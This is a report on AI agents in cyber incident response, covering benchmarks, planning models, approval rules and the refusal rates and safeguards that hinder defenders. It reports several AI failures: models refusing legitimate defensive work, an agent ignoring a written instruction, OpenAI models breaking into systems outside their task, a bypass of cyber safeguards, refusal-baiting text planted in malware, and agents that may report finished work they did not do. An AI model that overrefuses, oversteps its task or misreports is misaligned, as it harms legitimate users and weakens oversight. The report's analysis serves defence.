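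Each agent received a read-only copy of the disk, the alerts from a security product, and the results of scans for known vulnerabilities and unsafe settings. It had to report what had happened and write a remediation plan. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions were the kind that set off alerts. The rest left traces that an agent could find only by searching the disk.

Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints, each covering one problem, such as a malicious scheduled task. An agent could earn up to three points for detection (finding the problem, supporting the finding with evidence and identifying the cause) and up to two for planning (proposing a correct step and making the fix complete). Three models from different developers graded the reports, and the researchers averaged their scores. A human expert also graded ten reports on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing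 the models' grades. The expert's grades differed from the models' by only 0.15 points on average.

The table shows nine of the 23 models. The last two columns cover persistence mechanisms, such as restart settings.

| Model | Detection, overall | Planning, overall | Detection, persistence | Planning, persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% | 72.1% | 45.8% |
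| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% | 79.0% | 46.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% | 68.4% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.2% | 53.4% | 69.0% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 61.2% | 56.1% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% | 48.7% | 24.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.4% | 32.9% | 38.4% | 22.0% |

No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten servers. That standard is strict, with an average of 28 checkpoints per server, and the study includes no scores for human responders. But the standard matters in practice because an intruder needs only one remaining way in to return.

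Claude Opus 4.7's lead is also less secure than it looks, because its overall scores are averages over only nine of the ten servers. It refused to work on the other one, which had been infected by a self-spreading software package. If the refusal counted as zero, its detection score would fall to about 71% and its planning score to about 59%.

Every model in the study scored higher on detection than on planning. GPT-5.5 earned 96.5% of the detection points on a server attacked through a well-known flaw in the logging software Log4j, but only 33.3% of the planning points. The plans were more often incomplete than wrong. Agents typically said to stop the malicious process or delete the file, but left out replacing the exposed passwords, blocking the outgoing connection or checking that the server's normal services still worked. They rarely proposed testing whether a fix had worked.

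Agents were best at finding malicious programs, files and addresses, with an average detection score of 75.4%. These tend to set off alerts, which give the agent a place to start. The average for persistence was 58.8%, because a setting that restarts malware can sit unused in a configuration file until someone reboots the machine. A conventional scanner that Alibaba sells earned 2.1% of the persistence points on the same disks, so an agent is a useful addition to a scanner. But the best planning score for persistence, from Qwen3.7 Plus, was 49.4%, so a responder with only an agent's plan should rebuild the machine instead of cleaning it.

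The simplest improvement was to give some agents a written procedure. It contained a working incident-response team's general instructions on how to search a machine and organise repairs, with no answers to the test cases. GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26% to 83%. On persistence, Claude Opus 4.7's detection score rose from 68% to 88% and its planning score from 49% to 75%. Some of the gain may come from a shared idea of what a good report contains, because the instructions came from an Alibaba product and Alibaba also helped design the test.

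The procedure sometimes made detection worse. GLM-5.1 lost 12 percentage points on one server and 11 on another, probably because it stopped when it reached the end of the listed categories. A responder could reduce this risk by running one search with the checklist and another for anything the checklist omits.

*SecRespond* leaves out much of a real cleanup. The agents had no memory image, so they could not find malware that existed only in memory. They also never carried out their plans, so the scores do not show whether a command would have failed, broken a service or alerted an intruder who was still connected.

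### Models that choose the next step

Hammar and colleagues built a model specifically to plan a response. They started with DeepSeek-R1-14B, an open-weight model small enough for ordinary hardware, and trained it on incidents paired with suitable actions. They collected 500 examples by attacking a test network of 64 machines, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 to write similar ones, bringing the total to 68,000. Before training, the model usually chose the right type of action, such as containment, but its answer matched the reference action only 16% of the time. Training raised this to 89%, though Hammar and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the model learning the style of the reference answers.

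The system also extracts identifiers such as vulnerability numbers from the logs, looks up recent threat information about them in an outside database and adds it to the prompt. A model trained before the Log4j flaw was discovered in 2021 might only suggest isolating the server. With the flaw's description in its prompt, it can suggest the specific fix.

The model proposes three possible next steps and simulates three complete recoveries from each, and the software chooses the step with the shortest average recovery. This is meant to filter out hallucinated actions, which Hammar and colleagues define as those that do not shorten the expected remaining recovery time. Such actions should lead to longer simulated recoveries than useful ones. The definition covers useless actions better than harmful ones. A step that speeds up recovery but stops payroll for a day would count as useful, unless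 someone had accounted for that disruption in the model.

If each proposal has an independent probability *h* of being useless, the probability that all *N* are useless is *h*<sup>*N*</sup>. If *h* is 50%, the probability that three proposals are all useless is 12.5%. In practice, someone has to estimate *h* by checking a sample of *L* actions. The probability that the true value exceeds the estimate by at least *ε* is at most e<sup>−2*ε*²*L*</sup>. For the 30 actions that Hammar and colleagues checked, 99% confidence requires a margin of about 28 percentage points, so if they had measured a rate of 20%, they could have concluded only that the true rate was probably below 48%.

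Producing one useful proposal is not enough, because the software also has to choose it. Hammar and colleagues prove that it will if

*δ* > 2*ηJ*(*J̃* + 1),

where *δ* is the smallest time saved by a useful action, *η* is the model's largest error in predicting what an action will do, and *J* and *J̃* are the longest expected recovery times in reality and in the simulation. This is a demanding condition. If both recovery times are 13 units and a useful action saves one, *η* has to be below about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 2. A model that gave 98% probability to an outcome that always occurs would already have an error of 0.04. The method can work without meeting the condition, but then the case for it rests on experiments.

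Hammar and colleagues tested their small model on logs from 25 incidents in four public collections, along with five false alarms. Its average recovery time was 13.46 units, 17% shorter than Gemini 2.5 Pro's (16.21) and 22% shorter than o3's (17.28). On one of the four collections, there was almost no difference. Without the simulated recoveries, the small model needed 20.87 units, longer than any of the larger models. Much of its advantage therefore comes from comparing several options before choosing, which a larger model could do too.

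Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, added a way to detect wrong assumptions about the attack. Their small model predicts the next security alert as well as the next stage of recovery. If the actual alert is very different from the prediction, GPT-5.2 suggests another explanation of what the attacker is doing, and the small model plans again. They report recovery up to 23% faster than with DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which newer models have since overtaken.

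### What the planners did not have to do

Researchers ran the attacks behind these results on test networks and recorded the alerts. The planners wrote recovery actions in response to the saved logs, but nobody carried out those actions or gave an intruder the chance to react. Hammar and colleagues also tried their model on two simulated networks, where it did about as well as software trained separately for each network.

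In both studies, a "faster" response is one with fewer steps or fewer unnecessary ones, because each action counts as one unit of time and an unnecessary action counts as two. In a separate illustration, Hammar and colleagues estimate that a response might take 151 minutes, 120 of them spent copying the evidence. Skipping a one-minute command would save one unit in the test but only one of those 151 minutes. Gao and colleagues also relied on GPT-5.2 to judge which actions were unnecessary, although it was part of the system they were testing.

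The reference answers have gaps too. The published, condensed version of the ransomware plan includes copying the server's disk but not its memory, and it has no step for replacing passwords. A model could match that plan exactly and still leave a stolen password in use.

Gao and colleagues' instructions to their model make this kind of mistake hard to notice. They describe recovery as six yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the responder has removed the attacker, which can change from false to true but never back. In the accounts-office case, the planner would record the intruder's removal on Sunday and could not change that record after the login on Monday. A practical system has to be able to reopen a finished stage when new evidence appears.

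Planning also takes time. Gao and colleagues' system needed an average of 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to produce a five-step plan. Hammar and colleagues warn that a delay of a few minutes can let ransomware encrypt systems or spread. A company that uses such a planner should therefore have a simple containment rule that takes effect first.

### What an agent may do without approval

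Hammar and colleagues intend their model as an adviser and say that people still have to oversee critical decisions. To decide which ones are critical, a company can ask whether it can undo the action and how much damage it would do if the agent were wrong. The table applies these tests to the accounts-office case.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Damage if the agent is wrong | Who should decide |
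|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs and copy evidence to separate storage | It changes nothing on the original | Wasted time and storage | Agent |
| Block one outside address for an hour | Yes, in minutes | One service may stop working | Agent, with automatic expiry |
| Isolate one employee's computer | Yes, in minutes | One person cannot work | Agent, under a rule agreed in advance |
| Suspend an ordinary user's account | Yes, in minutes | One person cannot log in | Agent, under a rule agreed in advance |
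| Isolate the file server | Yes, but not the lost work | The whole company may stop | Person |
| Replace the backup account's password | Only with difficulty | Backups may fail unnoticed | Person who runs the backups |
| Delete files, wipe a disk or rebuild a computer | No, unless a good copy exists | Lost data and evidence | Person, after checking the copy |
| Restore a backup over current data | No, unless a good copy exists | Lost work, or the return of the malware | Person |
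| Reconnect a cleaned computer | Yes, but the intruder may already have spread | A second intrusion | Person, after verification |

The same command can belong in different rows depending on its target. Isolating a laptop is a minor nuisance in most offices but a serious risk if the laptop controls medical equipment. The company has to list its critical machines and accounts before an incident because an agent may be unable to identify them from a disk image.

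Waiting for approval can also do damage. If ransomware is spreading at 3 a.m. and nobody answers the phone, an agent that can isolate an employee's computer without approval may save the rest of the network. The rule that permits this should limit how many machines the agent can isolate in an hour. Otherwise an intruder could plant misleading evidence that causes the agent to shut down the company.

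As in the lab, separate software has to enforce these limits, because an agent may ignore a written instruction. Claude did so in the LimaCharlie workshop. The agent's account should not have permission to wipe a disk or change a service password. A different program should carry out those actions after a person approves them.

An approval request should state the exact command, the machine it will affect, the evidence for it, the likely disruption and how to reverse it. Approval should cover only that command and expire quickly, because the situation may change while the request is waiting. For a disk wipe, the program can also block the command until it has confirmed that the evidence copy exists and matches its recorded hash.

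A person who receives 200 such requests in a night will probably stop reading them. It is better to group related actions into one request, such as a list of 40 passwords to replace, with the programs that depend on each. In the accounts-office case, the person who runs the backups could notice that the backup account is missing from that list.

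## Why hosted models refuse defenders, and how often

An agent can analyse malware or plan a cleanup only if its model doesn't refuse and no filter blocks the request. In the accounts-office case, the responder might give a hosted model the script that installed the malicious program and ask how the program restarts itself and why the antivirus software missed it. Someone who wanted to build similar malware could send the same script and questions. Providers try to block requests from malware authors, and they sometimes block responders' requests too.

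### Why the text rarely reveals intent

Defenders spend much of their time on attackers' material. They decode payloads, study exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and read logs of an intruder's commands. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how a persistence mechanism works. A defender trying to remove the mechanism and an attacker trying to build one may ask this in exactly the same words.

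The content of a request still gives some indication of whether its purpose is defensive. Writing new ransomware is hard to justify as incident response, and searching 40 computers for a known file hash is of little use to an attacker. Most reverse engineering falls between these extremes. An explanation of how a program avoids antivirus software helps a defender write a detection rule, but it could also help the program's author improve the next version.

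A responder can explain who they are and why they are asking, but an intruder can type the same explanation. A model running as an agent has even less evidence of who is asking and why, because most of the text it reads is tool output such as decompiled code. Some malware authors exploit this by planting text meant to provoke a refusal.

### How models and filters handle the ambiguity

A model learns to refuse from training examples and applies what it has learned to similar requests. It receives the whole conversation, so a stated purpose can make it more or less likely to refuse. It may also refuse a request once and answer it the next time, or help with only part of it.

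The provider sets a threshold for how suspicious a request must be before a classifier, usually a smaller model, blocks it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that in Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the system passed blocked requests about cybersecurity to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and told the user. A responder could therefore still get an answer from the weaker model.

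Some innocent requests are blocked deliberately. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by the technology news site The Stack that it had set its cyber classifiers to stop some requests "that we know are likely benign". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a classifier that takes the same approach, blocking clearly harmful content, content with both good and bad uses, and a "safety margin" of content that is very likely harmless.

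A simple calculation shows why a provider might do this. Let *p* be the chance that a person will misuse the answer to a request, *H* the harm that a block would then prevent, and *C* the cost of turning away a legitimate user. Blocking is better on average when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If the harm from helping an attacker (*H*) is 99 times the harm from refusing a legitimate user (*C*), the provider should block any request with more than a 1% chance of misuse, even though nearly everyone who sends such a request may be innocent. But *H* is small if an attacker can easily get the same answer elsewhere, and *C* is large if the user is in the middle of an incident. A filter that receives only the text cannot tell whether a request comes from a hospital fighting ransomware or a curious student, so it has to treat both alike.

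Providers also have reason to be strict, because failing to stop an attacker can get a model withdrawn for a time, while refusing a legitimate responder usually annoys only one customer. According to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the US government used export controls in June 2026 to stop Anthropic distributing Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards. It also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its safeguards. Anthropic re-released its models with stronger cyber protections on 30 June, about two weeks before Hugging Face began investigating its intrusion.

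### How often filters interrupt work

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes an obvious mistake, in which a user who asked "What is protein?" was moved to a weaker model, though the same question later got a normal answer.

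The 5% figure is weak evidence of how often the filter interrupts incident responders, because it is an average over all users, few of whom work in security. If security work made up 3% of sessions, the filter could interrupt every security session and still stay under 5%. The figure also predates the stronger cyber protections of 30 June.

Even a low rate of blocks can disrupt a long investigation. If each request has an independent 2% chance of being blocked, an analysis that takes 30 requests has about a 45% chance of at least one block. In practice, blocks cluster around certain material, so some investigations will have none and others will be stopped repeatedly at the same exploit.

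A person who gets a refusal can reword the question or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues worry that an agent may instead fail silently and report that it has finished, unless the surrounding software records refusals as a separate status.

### Refusals in a student competition

Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, made the most detailed measurements of refusals. They collected 2,390 single-question conversations from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. The organisers authorise this work, so a model that refuses in these conversations is generally turning away a legitimate user.

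The study covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Campbell and colleagues used automated keyword searches to sort the prompts by task, to find prompts with attack-related terms or a claim of authority, and to find signs of refusal in the answers.

| Prompts | Counted as refusals |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
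| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| No attack-related term | 11.2% |
| Attack-related term | 30.5% |
| Attack-related term, no claim of authority | 28.7% |
| Attack-related term and a claim of authority | 50.0% |

These rates are high for work that everyone involved had approved, and highest for some of the tasks responders most need help with. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary for general readers, adds that models seemed slightly more willing to help when a student described damage already under way, but gives no figures.

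### How the study counted refusals

Campbell summarizes the 12.2% as "outright refusal" and says vague answers would raise it. But the paper's 12.2% already combines flat refusals, polite deflections and answers too general to use. The published search patterns match apologies, statements of inability, references to policy and warnings about misuse, so they would miss a vague answer that contained none of these phrases. The figure is therefore best read as the share of answers that contained a refusal or warning phrase.

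Some of those phrases are common in helpful answers about security. One pattern matches "potentially malicious", so if a student asked about a suspicious script and the model correctly called it potentially malicious, the study would count the answer as a refusal. Another matches "could be used for", which a model might naturally use to explain why an open port is dangerous. These errors probably inflate the refusal rates for malware analysis and hardening more than those for ordinary questions.

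Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and counted 35% as refusals, while the automatic search had counted 50%. The two methods agreed on 80% of the answers. It follows that 35 of the 100 answers the search flagged were not refusals, and that it missed five refusals among the other 100. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds.

That conclusion is too confident for the overall rate. Only 12.2% of the full collection was flagged, compared with half of the checked sample, so missed refusals affect the overall rate much more there. If the same error rates apply, about 190 of the 291 flagged answers were real refusals and the search missed about 105 others, for a total rate of about 12%. Because the estimate of missed refusals is based on only five answers, the true rate could easily be between 9% and 18%.

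The rates for individual tasks are less certain still. Campbell and colleagues do not report how many prompts each task had, so 43.8% could mean seven refusals among 16 prompts or 70 among 160. The keyword sorting also affects the comparison, because a prompt that matched several tasks went to the first one on a fixed list, and log analysis was last. A question about malware in a log therefore counted as malware analysis. The log category contained only prompts with none of the earlier tasks' keywords, so its zero refusals do not mean that a model will read an intruder's log.

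### Attack words and claims of authority

Campbell and colleagues describe the prompts with and without attack-related terms as equivalent in meaning, but the refusal rates of 30.5% and 11.2% come from different prompts. Students who write "exploit" or "payload" may be asking for something more dangerous than those who don't. The difference is too large to be chance, but we can't tell how much of it comes from the words themselves. A better test would send each request in both wordings.

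Attack-related words also account for few of the refusals. The published percentages imply that about 118 prompts contained one of the 11 listed terms and that 36 of these were refused. The other 255 refusals, 88% of all refusals, were for prompts with none of the terms.

Campbell and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a refused prompt above an answered one, so guessing would score 50%. Classifiers that used attack-related terms and claims of authority scored 57%, while those that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's overall meaning, scored 83%. The models were evidently responding to the general subject of a request, so avoiding a few words is unlikely to prevent refusals.

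The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both an attack-related term and a claim of authority, also has the weakest support. The percentages imply that the models refused five of only ten such prompts. If claims of authority made no difference, the models would still refuse at least five of the ten by chance about one time in seven.

The evidence is better for claims of authority in general. The models refused 21.8% of prompts with such a claim and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers had a model remove the claims, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. However, they don't report resending the original prompts unchanged for comparison, and models often answer a repeated question differently.

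The label is also loose. It includes phrases such as "blue team", the usual name for defenders in an exercise, "pentest", "our network" and "defender", so a question about Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software, could count as a claim of authority. In one of the paper's examples, a student wanted a program to try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train competitors. That may be legitimate in a competition, but it is hard to recognise as defence.

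Such claims are weak evidence because anyone can type them. They might even be a warning sign, if attackers make them more often than defenders do. The study can't test this because it includes no attackers. It measures how often models refused legitimate users, but not how many attackers would get help if the models refused less.

The percentages are also a poor guide to hosted models in late 2026. All three models date from 2024, the users were students, and each conversation was a single question instead of a long investigation by an agent. Providers have since added stricter filters to more capable models. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result, so the study does not show whether refusals made any team's defence worse.

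### Hugging Face's blocked requests

Two investigations of the July 2026 intrusion provide more recent evidence, though no rates. Hugging Face first sent its analysis to leading models through their providers' commercial services. The requests included large volumes of real attack commands, exploit payloads and command-and-control data, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The company then moved the work to GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Log analysis had drawn no refusals in the student competition, but the log in this case was a record of an attack.

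The disclosure of 16 July does not name the models or providers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. A Russian news report, *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* (Antipov, 2026), gives the same names and attributes them to Hugging Face's official account, so the two reports may share a source. Anthropic makes both models, but the disclosure refers to "providers" in the plural. Hugging Face may have tried other models too, or worded the disclosure loosely.

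The accounts also differ on whether the models refused the requests or filters blocked them. According to the disclosure, the providers' safeguards blocked them. Antipov writes that the models refused much of the work because their protections treated taking an exploit apart almost like using it. The distinction matters because a provider can switch off a filter for a single customer.

Cisco Talos says that changing models delayed the response, which is very likely, but Hugging Face has not said by how much. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that a company in the middle of an incident cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get its account flagged. Delangue has a commercial interest in this view because his business depends on open models, but the risk of losing an account during an investigation is real.

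A hosted model might have been a poor choice for this log even without the blocks. The log contained stolen credentials, and analysing it locally kept them inside the company.

The problem does not seem to be limited to live attack data. In a letter titled *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes asking two hosted agents, running on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review the security of an open-source project by his own team. One stopped early and the other proposed switching to a less capable model. The team finished the review with open-weight models. It also promotes its own software for running such models, so it may benefit from this account.

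### The filters that hindered METR

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is a clearer example because the model stayed the same. Wijk and colleagues had trouble with cyber classifiers when they began using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' transcripts. OpenAI then let them use the same model without those classifiers, and they call this access "crucial for our work". For some of the analysis, they also used a version from which OpenAI had removed other restrictions.

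The model could therefore do the analysis, and the filters were a major obstacle. Wijk and colleagues do not say how many requests the filters blocked or how much time the team lost. They were also unusually well placed to get help, because they were working at OpenAI's offices on data that OpenAI had supplied. This gave the company far better evidence of their purpose than a prompt could. A small company dealing with an intruder has no such relationship with its model provider.

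### The case for the safeguards

The same intrusion is an example of what cyber safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI said in its first announcement that its models had run with "reduced cyber refusals" for the test, and it had also switched off the filters that its public products use. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) notes that the public versions have stronger safeguards designed to block such attacks.

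OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe, citing three kinds of evidence. In its tests, the filters that screen customers' requests flagged models' high-risk answers to ExploitGym tasks. A second model that reviews an agent's actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tried. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by more than 99% when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public coding agent.

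OpenAI ran these tests itself after the incident and describes the last two as preliminary. Wijk and colleagues did not assess whether the classifiers would have prevented the attack, but they think classifiers would probably have blocked many of its steps. Their opinion carries some weight because they had read the transcripts and the filters had also hindered them.

Blocking many of the attack's steps could have been enough to stop it. A long attack, like a long investigation, needs many requests to succeed, so even a small chance of a block on each one adds up. But the agents were persistent and often found another route after a failure, so filtering each request separately might only have slowed them.

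ExploitGym asks a model to write working exploits, so a request filter that flags those answers flags the authorised task as well as any break-in that grows out of it. OpenAI turns the filters off for such tests because they would keep it from measuring what the models can do. The filters would probably have stopped the intrusion by stopping the whole exercise, just as they stopped defenders whose material looked like an attack.

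OpenAI's other two safeguards do not necessarily have this drawback. A reviewer that checks whether an agent is about to enter a system outside its task could let the agent read an exploit but stop it from using one. OpenAI's results do not show how often this reviewer would interrupt a legitimate investigation, but restrictions on actions probably burden forensic work less than restrictions on subject matter.

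The main objection to the filters is that attackers can avoid them by choosing an open-weight model with fewer restrictions. Cisco Talos makes this argument and reports that state-sponsored groups banned by providers moved to models on their own machines. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote on X that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. If the open model is as good as the hosted one, the filter prevents little harm and mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules.

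That argument depends on how far hosted models are ahead of open ones. If hosted models are much better at finding and exploiting flaws, blocking attackers is valuable even if they switch to an open model, but defenders also lose more when a filter blocks them. If open models are nearly as good, as Talos believes, the filters protect less, but a defender who can run an open model also loses less by switching. Hugging Face had the hardware and expertise to switch during an incident. Most organisations do not, and for them a block can mean going back to manual work while the intruder is still active.

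Weighing these effects properly requires knowing how many attackers the filters stop as well as how many defenders. The competition study measured only refusals of defenders, and OpenAI's tests measured only detection of dangerous behaviour. A provider could run both kinds of test on the same filter and publish the results together.

Although Hugging Face would gain customers if people gave up on hosted models, it says that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It complains that the safeguards cannot distinguish responders from attackers. OpenAI made that distinction for METR, but only because it already knew who the investigators were.

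## Getting a model that will do the work

Before an incident, a security team can join a verified-access programme, in which a provider relaxes its cyber safeguards for vetted defenders. It can also set up an open-weight model on machines it controls, or hire a company that already has access. These arrangements fail for different reasons, so a team that relies on AI agents should have at least two ready.

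### Two versions of one model

Anthropic now offers its strongest public model in two versions with different access rules. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) describes them as the same underlying model at the same price. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but users have to apply for Mythos. Opus 4.8 still answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable blocks.

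Fable's filters have become less intrusive, with about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in Anthropic's early testing than with Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). If a responder's chance of a block fell from 2% to 0.8% per request, the chance of at least one block in a 30-request analysis would fall from 45% to 21%. But the 60% is an average over all users, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. Many of the requests that now get through may be ordinary programming questions.

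In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". Ordinary users can still sort security alerts and fix known flaws. In the accounts-office case, the responder could probably use Fable to assess the firewall alert, but would probably be blocked when examining the malicious program.

### Verified access

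Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers on 6 October 2026. OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, follows the company's Trusted Access for Cyber rules and has had two tiers since August. The table compares the tiers meant for incident responders. It draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The terms on client work come from OpenAI's June help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

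| | Anthropic: Defense Access | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Organisations and individuals who do authorised security work |
| Work it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking vulnerabilities | Incident response, malware analysis, finding vulnerabilities, checking fixes |
| Models | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, in recent versions | General models, including GPT-5.6 Sol |
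| Identity checks | Photo ID for the applicant, sometimes a live selfie; registration details for an organisation | Identity verification and legal attestations |
| Account security | Multi-factor login and frequently replaced access keys | Hardware security keys for individual accounts |
| What stays blocked | Extortion, mass destruction of data, any request with a stated malicious purpose; authorised penetration tests need a higher tier | The model still refuses high-risk requests, such as penetration tests of live systems |
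| Work for clients | Needs separate approval | Not allowed under the June terms |
| Target for a decision | Two days | None given |

Most responders don't need the higher tiers, which are for people who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. These tiers include Anthropic's Red Team Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Red. Anthropic's third tier, Specialized Access, covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.

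Removing a filter may not be enough to get a model to do the work. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced attack work, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the ordinary safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, because the model itself refused nearly all of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Daybreak Red version that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. These figures are weak evidence about malware analysis, and OpenAI's announcement gives no equivalent figure for incident response. The best evidence on forensic work is still METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol, which became far more useful after OpenAI removed the cyber filters.

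Approval also doesn't guarantee that access will work during an incident. On most of Anthropic's business accounts, an administrator has to assign the access to particular users or workspaces, and approval for one account does not carry over to a customer's other accounts. The programme's list of models does not include Fable, so an approved responder whose agent still uses Fable will presumably keep getting blocked. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will stop accepting API keys, the stored passwords that many automated tools use to reach a model. Tools that a team set up in the autumn and hasn't updated could then fail to connect.

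Confidentiality remains a problem too. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. OpenAI's June terms also did not exempt participants from data retention by default. A company may therefore have good reason not to analyse a log full of stolen passwords with a hosted model, even if it has permission to do so.

### Access through another company

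The company in the accounts-office case may have nobody who regularly does security work, which would weaken its application for access. It could instead use a product or service that includes access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access carries the greatest risk because a malicious user can steer the model. A product that returns only a fixed kind of result, such as a security alert, carries much less risk. Anthropic is therefore working with security companies to put Mythos inside their products. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a similar OpenAI programme, launched in June, for vendors that serve other companies.

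The company could also hire an incident-response firm. Anthropic lets an approved firm's staff use Claude on a customer's case if the firm has a separate approval for that service, which takes about a week to get. The customer receives a finished report that the staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw answers. Anthropic can remove firms that serve customers without this separate approval, so a company should ask about the approval when it signs the contract. The contract should also entitle the company to the original records and commands behind each finding, because it can't check the report without them.

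Defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks can get more direct help from a programme Anthropic launched on 8 October, which provides models, threat research and on-site engineers (Anthropic, 2026). This could suit a small water utility, but it doesn't help an ordinary accounts office.

### Running a model without a provider

Hugging Face cites blocked requests and confidentiality as reasons to keep a local model ready. DeGrazia, in *When Frontier Models Say No*, adds that commercial providers limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time. Those limits suit an average user, but a responder may have to process months of logs in a day. DeGrazia teaches a SANS course on local models, and so has an interest in the subject, but does not recommend using only local models.

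DeGrazia also says local models can reduce costs when there is a lot of data, though this is true only at high volume. Suppose an agent makes 30 calls to Mythos 5.2, sends an average of 100,000 tokens each time and writes 60,000 tokens in total. At list prices of $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million written, the analysis costs about $26. If a suitable local server cost $5,000 a month to own and run, the team would need about 190 such analyses a month to break even. METR's investigation, with its $400,000 of credits, was large enough to justify buying hardware, although one server probably could not have read the transcripts in the time available. For most teams, a local model is insurance and will not save money.

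Cisco Talos argues more broadly for "operational sovereignty", meaning that the organisation itself decides what its AI may do. A provider can change a model or its rules without warning, so a procedure that worked last month may fail. Talos compares four ways to avoid this.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A model on the team's own hardware or private cloud | Full control over the model and its rules | High initial cost, months of waiting for processors, and scarce skills |
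| A model of the team's choice on a hosting company's machines | No hardware to maintain | Dedicated machines are scarce, and shared ones may bring back filters and data-sharing concerns |
| A hosted model, with a local one for refused requests | Little initial investment | Two systems to maintain, which may interpret the same request differently |
| A model shared by an industry group | Members split the cost and set the rules | Members have to agree on the rules, and may all need the model at once |

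Cisco sells security products and data-centre equipment, so it could profit if more companies ran their own models. The drawbacks it lists are still real, and its third arrangement is probably the most practical for a team that already uses a hosted model. Talos goes too far in promising that this arrangement guarantees a response, because the local model may also refuse, and a small model's answer may be wrong.

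A team that runs its own model loses the provider's oversight. OpenAI's coding agent has a review mode that checks risky actions before they run and can block destructive ones. A provider may also notice when someone steals an account or an employee misuses one. With a local model, the team has to set up permissions, logs and action checks itself, keep the server software patched, and test every new version of the model. If only one employee can do this, the fallback will be unavailable when that person is away.

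### Relying on Chinese models

O'Connor (2026) points out in *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review* that Chinese open-weight models have their own guardrails, which reflect the Chinese government's sensitivities, although Talos calls GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face switched to, unconstrained. An attacker could plant text on a forbidden political subject to stop the analysis, much as UAC-0099 did with its weapons request. A team is safer with two models from developers in different countries, since the same text is less likely to stop both.

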